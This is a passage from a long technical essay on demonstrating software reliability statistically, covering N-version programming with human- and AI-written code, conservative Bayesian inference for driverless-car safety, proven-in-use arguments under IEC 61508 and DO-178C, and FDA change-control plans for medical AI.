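The shared faults came mainly from the difficulty of the problem. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero. Students at both universities made the same mistakes.

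Programs can fail together even when their programmers make different mistakes, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a random tenth of these and on no others. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. If their failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in a million. Instead, they fail together on one in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often.

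Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several former students argued that a more disciplined development process would have removed most of the faults in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics' own experiments had not statistically tested whether programs fail independently. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics had run such a test on 20 programs from four universities, and it also rejected the hypothesis of independent failures.

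Voting helped in both experiments. In the Knight and Leveson experiment, the average failure rate fell from 700 per million inputs for single programs to 40 per million for groups of three. The failure counts imply that the rate would have fallen to about one per million if the programs had failed independently. In the NASA experiment, the rate fell from 6,000 to 200 per million.

AI models have now made extra versions easy to produce. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with 48 programs that AI agents had written in three languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the programs had the same geometrical error, calculating the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Voting among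 three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

Using different AI models helps somewhat. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs from twelve models on 224 competition-style problems. When three programs came from different models, voting among them achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have brought, compared with 27% when the same model had written all three.

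Voting therefore reduces failures, but a developer can't calculate the system's failure rate by multiplying the programs' failure rates together. A tester also can't justify the multiplication by showing that a particular set of programs fails independently. Butler and Finelli suppose that each program fails once in 10,000 hours and that coincident failures occur once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing will probably reveal no coincident failure, and a tester who then assumes independence will claim a failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is over 300 times too low. The safe alternative is to measure the rate of coincident failures directly, but that rate has to be as low as the target for the whole system, so measuring it takes as long as testing the whole system would.

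### When the past stops predicting the future

The 3/r rule assumes that the failure rate, the software and the conditions of use do not change. If any of these assumptions is false, the system can look safer than it is.

The failure rate isn't constant if faults build up while the program runs. Suppose a program slowly uses up its memory and crashes after 200 hours. Testers who run 10,000 copies for 100 hours each will record a million failure-free hours and miss the problem. A short test on many machines is equivalent to a long test on fewer machines only if the failure rate doesn't depend on how long the program has been running.

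Changes to the software are a bigger problem for cars. If a developer issued an update every month during RAND's 12.5-year test, the 275 million miles would be divided among 150 versions, with fewer than two million miles each. Adding those miles together assumes that no update made the car more dangerous. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do, which supports Littlewood's advice to count only the failure-free running since the last fix. But following that advice for a car would discard relevant evidence, since most updates leave most of the software unchanged.

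The environment can change too. Suppose a fleet matches the death rate of human drivers on the dry roads where it was tested, but is a hundred times as deadly in snow. If it expands until 1% of its miles are in snow, its overall death rate will roughly double, no matter how many miles it has already driven on dry roads.

The human rates used as benchmarks change over time and are not known exactly. The American traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a fleet could beat an old benchmark and still be less safe than current drivers. Many people don't report minor crashes, and Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that the true crash rate is 382 per 100 million miles, about twice the reported 190. They treat the human rates as exactly known, so their mileages for showing an improvement are too low.

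### Targets within reach

If the assumptions hold, the 3/r rule indicates roughly which claims a developer can support by testing alone. The times in the table below are for tests run at one demand a minute or, for hourly rates, in real time.

| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free operation for 95% confidence | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 demands | 3,000 demands | 2 days |
| 1 in 10,000 demands | 30,000 demands | 3 weeks |
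| 10⁻⁵ per hour | 300,000 hours | 4 months with 100 copies |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour | 30 million hours | 3.4 years with 1,000 copies |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion hours | 34 years with 10,000 copies |

A draft British nuclear guideline from 1991 told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Other writers often credit Littlewood and Strigini with a similar fixed limit, but they said in 2011 that they had never proposed one. The lowest failure rate a developer can demonstrate depends on the system, the testing budget and the confidence required.

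They still thought some requirements could not be shown to be met before a system entered service, and that the gap between what was required and what could be shown was growing. The combined target at Sizewell B was one failure in ten million demands, but the protection system for a proposed newer British reactor had to fail no more than once in a billion demands. Testing that requirement directly, at one demand a minute, would take 5,700 years.

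For driverless cars, a test fleet can feasibly show that crash and injury rates are no worse than those of human drivers. Showing the same for death rates would take a commercial fleet. If 5,000 cars each drove 50,000 miles a year, they would cover 275 million miles in 13 months. The 11 billion miles needed to show a death rate 20% lower than that of human drivers would take them 45 years. Most of these miles would come after regulators had let the cars carry passengers. Kalra and Paddock therefore recommend pilot schemes and rules that regulators revise as results arrive. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that society could openly accept a less strict requirement for a system's early years. They call this a social and political decision about acceptable risk, and prefer it to claiming more than the technical evidence can prove.

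## Combining earlier verification with operating experience

A developer who has proved parts of a program correct, reviewed the rest and run it through millions of simulated miles has some reason to trust it before it drives on the road. The 3/r rule doesn't include this evidence, but a Bayesian analysis can include it as a prior. If the evidence is strong, the car needs fewer road miles to demonstrate its reliability.

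### Why an ordinary prior is dangerous

A full prior gives a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody has evidence detailed enough to support one. Suppose two assessors are each 90% sure that a fleet of automated cars will have a death rate of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile, a hundredth of the human rate in the RAND study. They differ only about the remaining 10%, where one expects the cars to cause a death every million miles and the other expects them to be very slightly worse than human drivers.

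The fleet then drives ten million miles without a death. The first assessor is now more than 99.999% sure that the cars are safer than human drivers, because terrible cars would almost certainly have killed someone. The second is only 91% sure, because cars slightly worse than human drivers would get this far without a death about 90% of the time. The assessors disagree because they made different assumptions about how dangerous the cars would be if they weren't safer than human drivers, and neither had evidence for their assumption.

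Statisticians often choose a standard curve instead. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) compare two that people use when they know little, the flat prior and the Jeffreys prior. With a flat prior, an assessor needs 275 million miles without a death to be 95% sure that a fleet is at least as safe as human drivers. With the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to rates near zero, the assessor needs about 176 million. With 43 deaths on record, the distances needed under the two priors are within about 1% of each other. The shape of the prior therefore matters most when there are few or no failures, as is usual with safety-critical software.

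### The most pessimistic prior that fits

In conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), the assessor states only beliefs that the evidence supports, without choosing a shape for the prior distribution. The method then searches all the priors consistent with those beliefs for the one that gives the worst conclusion. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains that this makes the assessor as critical of the software as the evidence allows.

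Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues give a simple case in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. An expert is 99% sure that a protection system fails less often than once in 2,000 demands, but makes no other claim about its failure rate. At worst, the system fails once in 2,000 demands if the expert is right and every time if the expert is wrong. The chance of failure on the next demand is then 0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1, or about one in 95, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance that the expert is wrong. A single success rules out a system that always fails, and after 50 demands without a failure, the worst-case chance of failure on the next demand drops to about one in 1,745.

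By this reasoning, regulators with no operating data need to be 99.91% sure that software fails no more than once in 10,000 demands before they can accept a weaker claim of one failure in 1,000. The Sizewell B regulators were not sure enough of the stronger claim to accept it, and fell back to the weaker one. Engineers tested the software statistically after the station had its licence, and the results supported the weaker claim.

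Zhao and colleagues apply CBI to cars. The assessor states a confidence θ that the death rate is no higher than an engineering target ε, and wants to show that it is no higher than some less demanding limit p. The worst prior puts all of θ exactly at ε, so that good cars are no better than they have to be. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above p, where cars fail the requirement but are as hard as possible to catch. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the rate is within p is at least

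θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

To reach a required confidence c, the fleet has to drive about

n = ln[c(1 − θ) / (θ(1 − c))] / (p − ε)

Let p be the human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, ε a hundredth of p, and c 95%. If θ is 0.9, the logarithm is 0.747 and n is 69 million miles, a quarter of the 275 million that the classical rule requires. If θ is 0.5, n is 273 million miles, so a belief held at even odds barely reduces the required mileage. If θ is 0.1, n is 476 million miles, and the assessor would do better to use the classical rule.

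The 69 million figure is easy to oversell. An assessor who goes from 90% to 95% confidence has only halved the doubt, and the initial 90% was already confidence in a death rate a hundred times lower than the one in the final claim. CBI also never supports a claim stricter than ε, however far the fleet drives. With θ at 0.9, it requires more miles than the classical rule for any limit less than about a third above ε.

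### After one death

A death changes which prior is worst. The probability that cars with death rate x drive n miles with exactly one death is proportional to x(1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹, so the worst prior now gives good cars the lowest possible death rate. If good cars almost never kill anyone, a death strongly suggests that these cars are not good ones.

The assessor therefore has to state the lowest fatality rate a car could possibly have. Zhao and colleagues use one death in 10¹⁵ miles rather than zero, since a tyre can burst on a highway even if the software is perfect. With that lower limit, their formula gives the following distances for 95% confidence that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers.

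| Prior confidence in the target (θ) | Miles needed with no deaths | Miles needed with one death |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 1.96 billion |
| 50% | 273 million | 1.76 billion |
| 90% | 69 million | 1.56 billion |
| 95% | None | 1.49 billion |

Under CBI, a single death removes nearly all the advantage of a strong prior, whereas it raises the classical requirement only from 275 million to 435 million miles. The CBI result also depends on the floor assumed for the death rate, which has little evidence behind it. Raising the floor to one death in 10¹² miles cuts the requirement from 1.56 billion miles to about 920 million, and with no floor, no amount of driving would be enough.

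The method becomes too conservative when the record is long. In an example with 43 deaths and a limit 20% below the human rate, CBI requires 79 billion miles, while the standard priors require about 6.4 billion. Zhao and colleagues defend the extra distance as in the interest of public safety, but 43 deaths are fairly good direct evidence of a death rate, so there is little need for a prior.

Salako and Muhammad found in August 2026 that the level of detail in failure records also matters. They consider a monitor that watches the driving software and decides whether to intervene. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should, and some logs record a failure without its type. The missing detail makes no difference if there are no failures. After one failure, an assessor who doesn't know its type can recover 95% confidence with enough further successes, but an assessor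 who knows the type and has a floor only for the total failure rate can never recover it, because under the worst prior, a good monitor cannot fail in that way.

With a separate floor for each type, the assessor can recover. But in one case, after about 9 × 10¹¹ successes and then a failure, recovery takes about 10¹³ more successes, roughly a thousand times the number calculated from the coarse log. Knowing more can leave an assessor less confident because CBI is conservative only about the evidence it is given, and leaving out a detail can make its result too optimistic. Developers should record the type of every failure and look for evidence of how rare each type could plausibly be.

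### Where could 90% confidence come from?

CBI calculates a mileage from θ, but θ itself has to come from elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with the fraction of earlier, similarly verified systems that proved free of dangerous faults in long use. Failure-free simulation could then raise this figure, and doubts about the data should lower it. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* likewise proposes using the operating experience of earlier, similar systems.

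No such history exists for a complete driverless car. For an assessor with no earlier opinion, the rule is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so 90% confidence requires eight comparable predecessors that all met the target. Showing by the classical rule that just one of them had a death rate below 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile would take 27.5 billion miles without a death. That is far more than the 206 million miles the method saves, so a developer who could drive that far would have little need for it.

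The more promising source is a small safety monitor that doesn't rely on machine learning, such as a program that brakes when lidar detects a fixed obstacle ahead. Engineers can verify such a program by conventional methods. But its success also depends on the driving software, which determines the emergencies it has to handle. A new version of that software may make mistakes that the same monitor handles badly, even if it handled the previous version's mistakes well.

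Formal interviews can help experts express what they know as a probability, but those probabilities may not be well calibrated. A θ of 0.9 for a car is mostly an opinion until developers keep records of how often verified components later turn out to be faulty.

### A backup that may be perfect

Simple backups can also help an assessor estimate reliability. An assessor can't multiply the failure probabilities of two ordinary programs, because they tend to fail on the same hard inputs. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) offers a solution for systems in which either of two channels can make the system safe. Channel A is complex and will sometimes fail, while channel B is so simple that it may be perfect, meaning it will never fail dangerously however long it runs.

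Let a be the probability that A fails on a demand, and b the probability that B is imperfect. If B is perfect, the system is safe whatever A does. If B is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that it fails whenever A does. The system can therefore fail only if A fails and B is imperfect, and its probability of failure is at most

a × b

The multiplication is valid here because perfection is a property of the whole program and does not vary from one demand to the next. A's failure on a demand may be evidence that the demand is hard, but given the value of b, it is not evidence about whether B has any fault.

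In practice, the assessor doesn't know a and b exactly, and beliefs about them can be linked. If A fails in testing because its designers misunderstood the reactor, B's designers may have misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for causes common to both channels:

probability of system failure ≤ C + a × b

Their example uses 10⁻³ for a, 10⁻² for b and 10⁻⁵ for C, which gives about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Improving both channels to 10⁻⁴ would reduce the product to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be about 10⁻⁵ because of C. British nuclear guidance recommends claiming no less than 10⁻⁵ for common causes, so a total below that is hard to justify.

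An incident on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005 shows why C is needed. Two engines lost power because their tanks were empty, although there was plenty of fuel elsewhere on board. The computer that controlled fuel transfer had a fault that kept its commands from reaching the pumps. An independent unit monitored fuel levels, but the warning system was designed to suppress that unit's alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. The crew landed safely at Amsterdam. Even a perfect monitor would not have helped, because the mistake was in the rule for when to pass its alarm to the crew.

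Another version of the argument uses levels of confidence. An assessor who is 95% sure that a is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% sure that b is below 10⁻⁴ can multiply the two bounds and be at least 85% sure that the product is below 10⁻⁸. The doubts of 5% and 10% add up, so even a bound this small can have a 15% chance of being wrong.

Burns and Littlewood later applied the idea to software that runs continuously and has to meet deadlines, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*. If the full-featured channel misses a deadline once in 1,000 hours, and there is a 1% chance that the simple channel can ever miss one, both will miss a deadline together at most once in 100,000 hours on average. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand…*, extended the idea to a "quasi-perfect" backup, which has a tiny chance of failure instead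 of none.

This approach suits a reactor better than a car. Shutting down a reactor is nearly always safe, but a car that brakes unnecessarily on a motorway may cause a crash. A backup simple enough to be perfect may also be unable to recognize most of the dangers in city traffic.

### Growing a fleet in stages

Developers usually begin with a few cars and add more if nothing goes wrong. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculate how quickly the fleet can grow for a given level of risk. They estimate how likely the fleet is to get through its next period of operation without a mishap, rather than trying to establish a failure rate.

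Suppose an assessor is 92% sure that the self-driving software has no dangerous faults. For the other 8%, CBI assumes the worst case, in which the software is good enough to have survived so far but bad enough to fail soon. Even so, the assessor can be 95% sure that the fleet will operate without a mishap for five times as long as it already has. An assessor with no prior opinion would put the chance of that at only one in six.

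The factor of five applies to vehicle-months, so a growing fleet reaches the limit sooner. Five self-driving trucks that have operated in a mine for 24 months have accumulated 120 vehicle-months, enough to support 600 more, or ten years at the same fleet size. If the manufacturer adds ten trucks a month, the 600 vehicle-months last about ten months. Adding three a month for the first year and ten a month after that keeps this period above 15 months. The period lengthens again as safe operation accumulates, so the manufacturer can adjust production to the risk it is willing to take.

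Nobody can be 92% sure that a car for public roads has no dangerous faults, but for a short trial a very low accident rate is nearly as good as zero. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini imagine an assessor who is 80% sure that a car's accident rate is at most one per 100 million kilometres, and who accepts a 10% chance of an accident during the trial. At each stage, the cars can then drive up to three times as much as they have driven so far. One car drives for the first month, three for the second and nine for the third. Those 13 vehicle-months support 39 more, so the nine cars can continue for another 4.3 months.

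A mishap reduces the confidence to zero, and the method has no way to recover from it. That is reasonable for a test fleet, since a serious accident in the first 100,000 kilometres would be alarming if the target were one in 100 million kilometres. But the method is useless for a large commercial fleet, which will eventually have accidents even if its cars are acceptably safe.

*Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), the abstract of a talk, objects that expanding a fleet because its testing has been free of mishaps exposes other road users to undue risk, as does relying on arguments that the software is "probably perfect". It proposes expanding the fleet as the safety case becomes stronger instead. The objection has force because, in the example, people on the street bear a 10% risk that somebody else has accepted, and if the 80% was wishful thinking, the first warning may be a crash. However,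 companies already expand their fleets after periods without mishaps, and the calculation at least makes them state the risk. It is therefore useful for limiting expansion, but it is a poor justification for starting deployment.

### Carrying miles over to a new version or city

Earlier miles still count as evidence after an update or a move to a new city, but they count for less. Zhao and colleagues ask the assessor for a second number, φ, the confidence that the death rate in the new situation is no worse than in the old one. Suppose θ is 0.9 and the fleet has driven 69 million miles in city A without a death. If φ is 100%, all those miles count in city B and the fleet needs no more. If φ is 99%, it needs another 19 million miles in B. If φ is 80%, it needs 170 million.

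The last figure is higher than the 69 million miles that city A required with no earlier driving record, because the assessor was 90% sure that the engineering target was met in A but is only 80% sure that B is no worse than A. Extra miles in A can even increase the number required in B. An extremely long safe record suggests that A is an exceptionally easy place to drive, and under the worst prior B is not.

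In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (August 2026), Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao have the assessor state how confident they are that the system meets a reliability target in each environment. In their example, a car moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. The assessor is 80% sure in each season that the car fails in at most one in 10,000 scenarios, and 90% sure that it does no worse in summer than in winter. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, confidence that the car fails in at most one in 1,000 summer scenarios is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises that confidence to about 89.9%, where it levels off. The researchers estimate that the winter scenarios raise confidence as much as about 120 more summer scenarios would.

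Discounting the old evidence at roughly eight to one is more sensible than counting all or none of it. But the 90% is again a judgment. In the example, it is based on adverse conditions making up 9% of summer scenarios and 14% of winter ones. Those percentages depend on someone's choice of which conditions count as adverse, and a list based on rain and darkness could miss the extra children and cyclists on the streets in July.

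Software updates are harder to judge than seasonal changes, because weather records can't show that a retrained network is no worse than the old one. A long trend of improvement can't show this either, because it describes past updates on average. If the latest update made the car much more dangerous, a forecast based on that trend would not change until the next failure.

### What a strong prior cannot rescue

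For the strictest requirements, even a generous prior leaves too much to test. If an assessor is already 90% sure that a flight-control system's failure rate is at most 10⁻¹¹ per hour, and wants 95% confidence that it meets the aircraft requirement of 10⁻⁹ per hour, conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) cuts the failure-free operation needed from 3 billion hours to about 755 million. Running 10,000 copies day and night, it would still take almost nine years to accumulate those hours.

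Engineers can also misuse the method while believing they are being careful. The prior that gives the worst average failure rate is not the one that gives the lowest confidence that the failure rate is below a limit. Zhao and colleagues show that using one in place of the other makes the answer too optimistic, so each new question needs its own proof of which prior is worst.

The formulas for n also assume that each mile is an independent trial with the same chance of a death. In practice, driving conditions persist, so a car that has had an easy minute is probably on an easy road and will have another. In their monitor example, Salako and Muhammad allow the assessor some doubt about independence. Confidence then rises with the first failure-free decisions, as usual, but eventually falls towards zero, because a very long run without failures increasingly suggests a long spell of easy driving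 rather than a good monitor.

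## Service history in aviation, industrial control and medicine

Engineers in other industries relied on service records long before driverless cars existed. A company building a safety controller for a chemical plant may prefer an operating system that has run in thousands of factories to a new one. "Proven in use" is the argument that software is reliable enough because of its record in earlier service. It is most tempting when the software was not developed to a safety standard, because the service record then has to replace the missing development evidence.

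### Annex D and its 460,000 hours

Annex D of IEC 61508, Part 7, gives guidance on this argument for existing software. It uses the 3/r rule, usually with 99% confidence instead of 95%, which raises the multiplier from 3 to 4.6. To show that software fails less than once in 100,000 hours, a manufacturer therefore needs about 460,000 hours without a failure. That would take 52 years with one copy, or about six months with 100 copies.

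Each safety integrity level (SIL) covers a tenfold range of failure rates. For SIL 1, the range runs from one failure in 100,000 hours, the weakest claim that qualifies, to one in a million hours. The hours of operation needed as evidence therefore also depend on which rate in that range the manufacturer wants to demonstrate.

| Level | Failure-free hours for the least strict rate (99% confidence) | Failure-free hours for the strictest rate (99% confidence) |
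|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 460,000 | 4.6 million |
| SIL 2 | 4.6 million | 46 million |
| SIL 3 | 46 million | 460 million |
| SIL 4 | 460 million | 4.6 billion |

*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) uses the least strict rates. The Annex D table reproduced in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) uses the strictest. The table's 99% entry for SIL 1 is 460,000 hours. This looks like a misprint, because higher confidence should require more hours and the 95% entry is 3 million.

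### An operating system with 100 million hours

Ladkin and Littlewood describe a client who offers an assessor a real-time operating system for a continuous safety function at SIL 3. The client has detailed logs of about 100 million hours without a failure of that function. These logs support, with 99% confidence, an upper limit of 4.6 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, which is within the SIL 3 range. Assessors have told Ladkin that many developers would like to end their argument there.

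The calculation assumes a series of independent trials, so the assessor has to decide what counts as one trial. An operating system's response to a command can depend on everything that has happened since it started. So the only plausible trial is a complete run from start-up to shutdown, and its input is the whole timed sequence of data that arrived during the run. Such a sequence will almost never occur twice. Ladkin and Littlewood conclude that the new system would have to receive exactly the inputs in the logs, and they can't see how anyone could show that it will.

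The client can learn from the logs even if the same sequences never recur, provided that future runs come from the same distribution as past ones. An opinion poll can likewise be informative about people who weren't questioned if the sample came from the same population. But it is hard to show that future runs will come from the same distribution. For example, if the factories in the logs restarted their computers every week and the new plant will run for a year at a time, the logs contain no runs of that length.

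Separate runs can also affect each other. The Linux kernel leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up and uses the data left there to seed its random-number generator. Ladkin and Littlewood repeat a story about a programmer who cleared that memory and stopped the generator from working properly. Leftover data may rarely cause a dangerous failure, but the assessor can't assume that each run starts afresh.

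### Conditions for using the record

Before applying the arithmetic, an assessor has to establish that:

- every hour in the record comes from exactly the version that the new system will use;
- the new system will meet the same inputs and conditions, equally often;
- somebody detected and recorded every failure, including any that another failure hid;
- each trial started from a known state, or engineers identified and excluded those that did not;
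- the chance of failure stayed constant over time;
- the software does not depend on anything in its surroundings that the logs omit.

A very small difference in use can invalidate the service record. Some industrial software has a maintenance mode that disables the safety function. Technicians enter this mode with a special combination of inputs, and the supplier's records usually leave out the time spent in it. If the new plant occasionally produces that combination by accident, the software will fail there even though all its other inputs match the record.

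Hidden dependencies are an equal problem. Ladkin and Littlewood describe developers who had deliberately avoided GPS and assured assessors that their software did not use it. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

Missed failures weaken the evidence from a service record, just as a poor oracle weakens the evidence from a test. If users report only a tenth of failures, the 99% upper confidence limit on the operating system's failure rate rises to 4.6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the system qualifies for SIL 2 instead of SIL 3.

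The book chapter *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* says the conditions on versions and use are so strict that Annex D is "all but inapplicable in most cases". It also rejects relaxing them in return for lower confidence, because a slight change in input can completely change what software does. The Bayesian methods for carrying driving experience over to a new city attempt this kind of trade, but the assessor has to judge how much to discount the earlier experience.

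Some software comes close to meeting the conditions. For example, a protection function might store recent temperatures to detect when a vessel is heating too fast. Although the function has memory, an assessor can treat each short series of readings as a single input. If the function returns to the same starting state after every demand, the demands are separate trials. Some reactor protection systems work this way.

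### Product service history under DO-178C

Aircraft manufacturers can offer "product service history" as an alternative way to meet some DO-178C objectives. They might do this for software from another industry, or for an older product that lacks some of the required records. The standard sets no minimum number of hours of service, according to *Software Service History and Airborne Electronic Hardware Service Experience in Airborne Systems* (Mutuel, Bayle and Aime, 2016), a study for the FAA. The manufacturer and the certification authority agree case by case on what is enough.

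Under Annex D, failure-free hours support a failure rate, which corresponds to a SIL. Under DO-178C, the manufacturer instead argues that the service record provides as much confidence as the missing development work would have. The argument can include an estimated failure rate, but DO-178C does not convert that rate into a software level.

Mutuel and colleagues turned the existing guidance into a series of questions. Some are about how critical, novel and complex the product is. Others compare the old and new installations, including connected equipment, operating modes, and the range and frequency of the data. A unit that received altitudes up to 20,000 feet in one aircraft and will receive altitudes up to 40,000 feet in another would need a justification for the difference. Most sequences of answers lead the manufacturer to discard the service history. The main exception is some Level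 D software, whose failure would have only a minor effect.

Service records are often poor. Airlines typically send failure data in monthly batches, which may not give the exact time of each failure. A standard format for all products can also lose details that a reliability analysis needs. Mutuel and colleagues propose assessing equipment as a whole and setting a minimum service period for each level, but this would require changes to the certification guidance. Daniels and Tudor report strong industry pressure to accept commercial and open-source software based on its service history. RTCA and EUROCAE, which publish DO-178C, have directed a joint committee to write guidance on the subject.

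### Which faults are worth fixing?

The IBM data that Edward Adams published in 1984 also help show which faults are worth fixing. They come from problems that customers reported between 1975 and 1980 (Ladkin 2005, *Taking Software Seriously*). Adams sorted the faults in each product by how long one machine would run, on average, before a given fault caused a failure. The first two columns below show the data for one of the nine products, as reproduced by Littlewood. The third follows from them, because a fault that appears ten times as often causes ten times as many failures.

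| Average running time before the fault causes a failure | Share of faults | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 34.2% | 0.7% |
| 1,600 years | 28.8% | 1.7% |
| 500 years | 17.8% | 3.4% |
| 160 years | 10.3% | 6.3% |
| 50 years | 5.0% | 9.6% |
| 16 years | 2.1% | 12.7% |
| 5 years | 1.2% | 23.1% |
| 19 months | 0.7% | 42.5% |

About 2% of the faults cause two-thirds of the failures, while the 63% that cause failures least often account for less than 3%. Ladkin estimates that the best statistical testing will find faults that cause a failure at least once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. Only the faults in the last two rows cause failures that often. Testing could therefore prevent most failures of this product while leaving 98% of its faults in place.

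Fixing a rare fault can do more harm than good. Suppose a programmer removes a fault from the top row but has a 1% chance of introducing one from the bottom row. On average, the repair will cause about 30 times as many failures as it prevents. Adams concluded that once a program had been in use for hundreds of months, a typical user should generally wait for a defect to cause trouble before installing the fix.

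That advice suits an office computer better than an aircraft. A fault that appears once in 5,000 years causes about 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, 23 times the aircraft target for a catastrophic condition. If such a fault could bring down an airliner, the manufacturer would have to fix it and verify the repair thoroughly. Adams's rates describe accidental failures, so they can't be used to predict how often a fault will occur if an attacker can trigger it deliberately.

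An assessor also cannot substitute the number of bugs found before release for a service record. Fenton and Neil (1999) report in *Software metrics* that, in two releases of a large commercial system, almost all the faults found in testing were in modules that showed hardly any faults in service. They suggest that testers had examined those modules more thoroughly.

### Medical reports and missing failures

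In the United States, medical device manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused. They must also report malfunctions that could cause such harm if they happened again. Hospitals have reporting duties too, and individual doctors and patients can report voluntarily. The FDA collects these reports in a public database called MAUDE.

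The reports can alert regulators to a new danger, but they are a poor basis for estimating a failure rate because they omit the number of times people used the device safely, and many failures never reach the database. In 1986 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FDA heard about fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals. That figure is out of date because Congress strengthened hospitals' reporting duties in 1990, but under-reporting remains a serious problem.

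Suppose an infusion pump delivers five million treatments in a year and the FDA receives ten reports of overdoses. The rate appears to be two overdoses per million treatments, but if staff report only one overdose in ten, the true rate is 20 per million. If news coverage then leads staff to report half of them, the FDA will receive five times as many reports even though the pump is no more dangerous.

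Some software failures are especially easy to miss. If a program overlooks a small tumour on a scan, nothing signals the error. A doctor may find the cancer a year later without ever learning that the software should have detected it.

### Approving changes in advance

Manufacturers may want to retrain medical AI on new patients' data, but retraining creates a new version with a much shorter service record. The FDA addresses this with the predetermined change control plan, which it reviews before the device goes on sale. Under the FDA's latest guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and their possible effects.

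For example, the manufacturer of a program that detects strokes on brain scans could plan to retrain it every three months. The plan might require each version to detect at least 95% of strokes in a fixed set of test scans, with no more false alarms than before. The manufacturer could then release any version that met these requirements without asking the FDA each time. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* notes that this exemption from asking applies to an approved device only if the device remains safe and effective.

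Data from use can help the manufacturer retrain the program and detect a decline in performance, but permission to update it depends mainly on tests agreed beforehand. This is sensible because a three-month record is too short to support a strict claim about reliability. Even if experts checked one version's results on 10,000 scans and found no errors, the 3/r rule would support an upper limit of only about three errors per 10,000 scans.

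Most manufacturers of AI-enabled medical devices do not have a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), according to research covering 2023 to 2025 reported in RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The FDA has asked for public comment on measuring how these devices perform (Fenwick, *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*). Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* lists new frameworks for evaluating real-world performance among the agency's priorities for 2026. For now, the rules for approving planned changes are more developed than those for evaluating how the devices perform in use.

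### Useful for modest claims, or seldom valid?

Daniels and Tudor consider the statistical model fundamentally flawed for most software, because the chance of success changes as a program's memory and surroundings change. They imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it will run for 35,040 hours without failing and then fail on 29 February 2020. Ten thousand copies started together would accumulate 350 million failure-free hours and then all fail on the same day.

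Littlewood and his supporters can correctly reply that a record without a leap day does not represent future use, so the example does not meet the conditions of the mathematics and does not refute it. But this reply helps only an assessor who thinks of leap days. Daniels and Tudor object that, in practice, nobody can list everything a program depends on, and the GPS jammer is good evidence for this.

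Daniels and Tudor would rely instead on formal methods, better requirements and the processes in DO-178C. They support DO-178C by citing aviation's good accident record over nearly 30 years. But that record is also service history, and it covers many different programs, versions and aircraft. If a changing environment undermines the record of a single program as evidence, it should also weaken aviation's record.

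Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge that practitioners they respect think numerical claims about design faults invite self-delusion. They answer that choosing between certification methods still requires judging which one makes accidents less likely, and that probability is the natural way to express that judgment. They are right, although a probability is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it.

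The two sides disagree less about simple systems. Daniels and Tudor accept that the model might suit a safety interlock that keeps no memory of earlier inputs, and such an interlock is much like the protection functions that Ladkin and Littlewood consider suitable. For such a device, 4,600 representative demands with reliable records and no failures are good evidence that it fails on fewer than one in 1,000 demands. An operating system's 100 million hours of use are a good reason to choose it over an untried alternative, but they don't establish that it meets SIL 3 in a new plant.

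## Crash records of driverless cars

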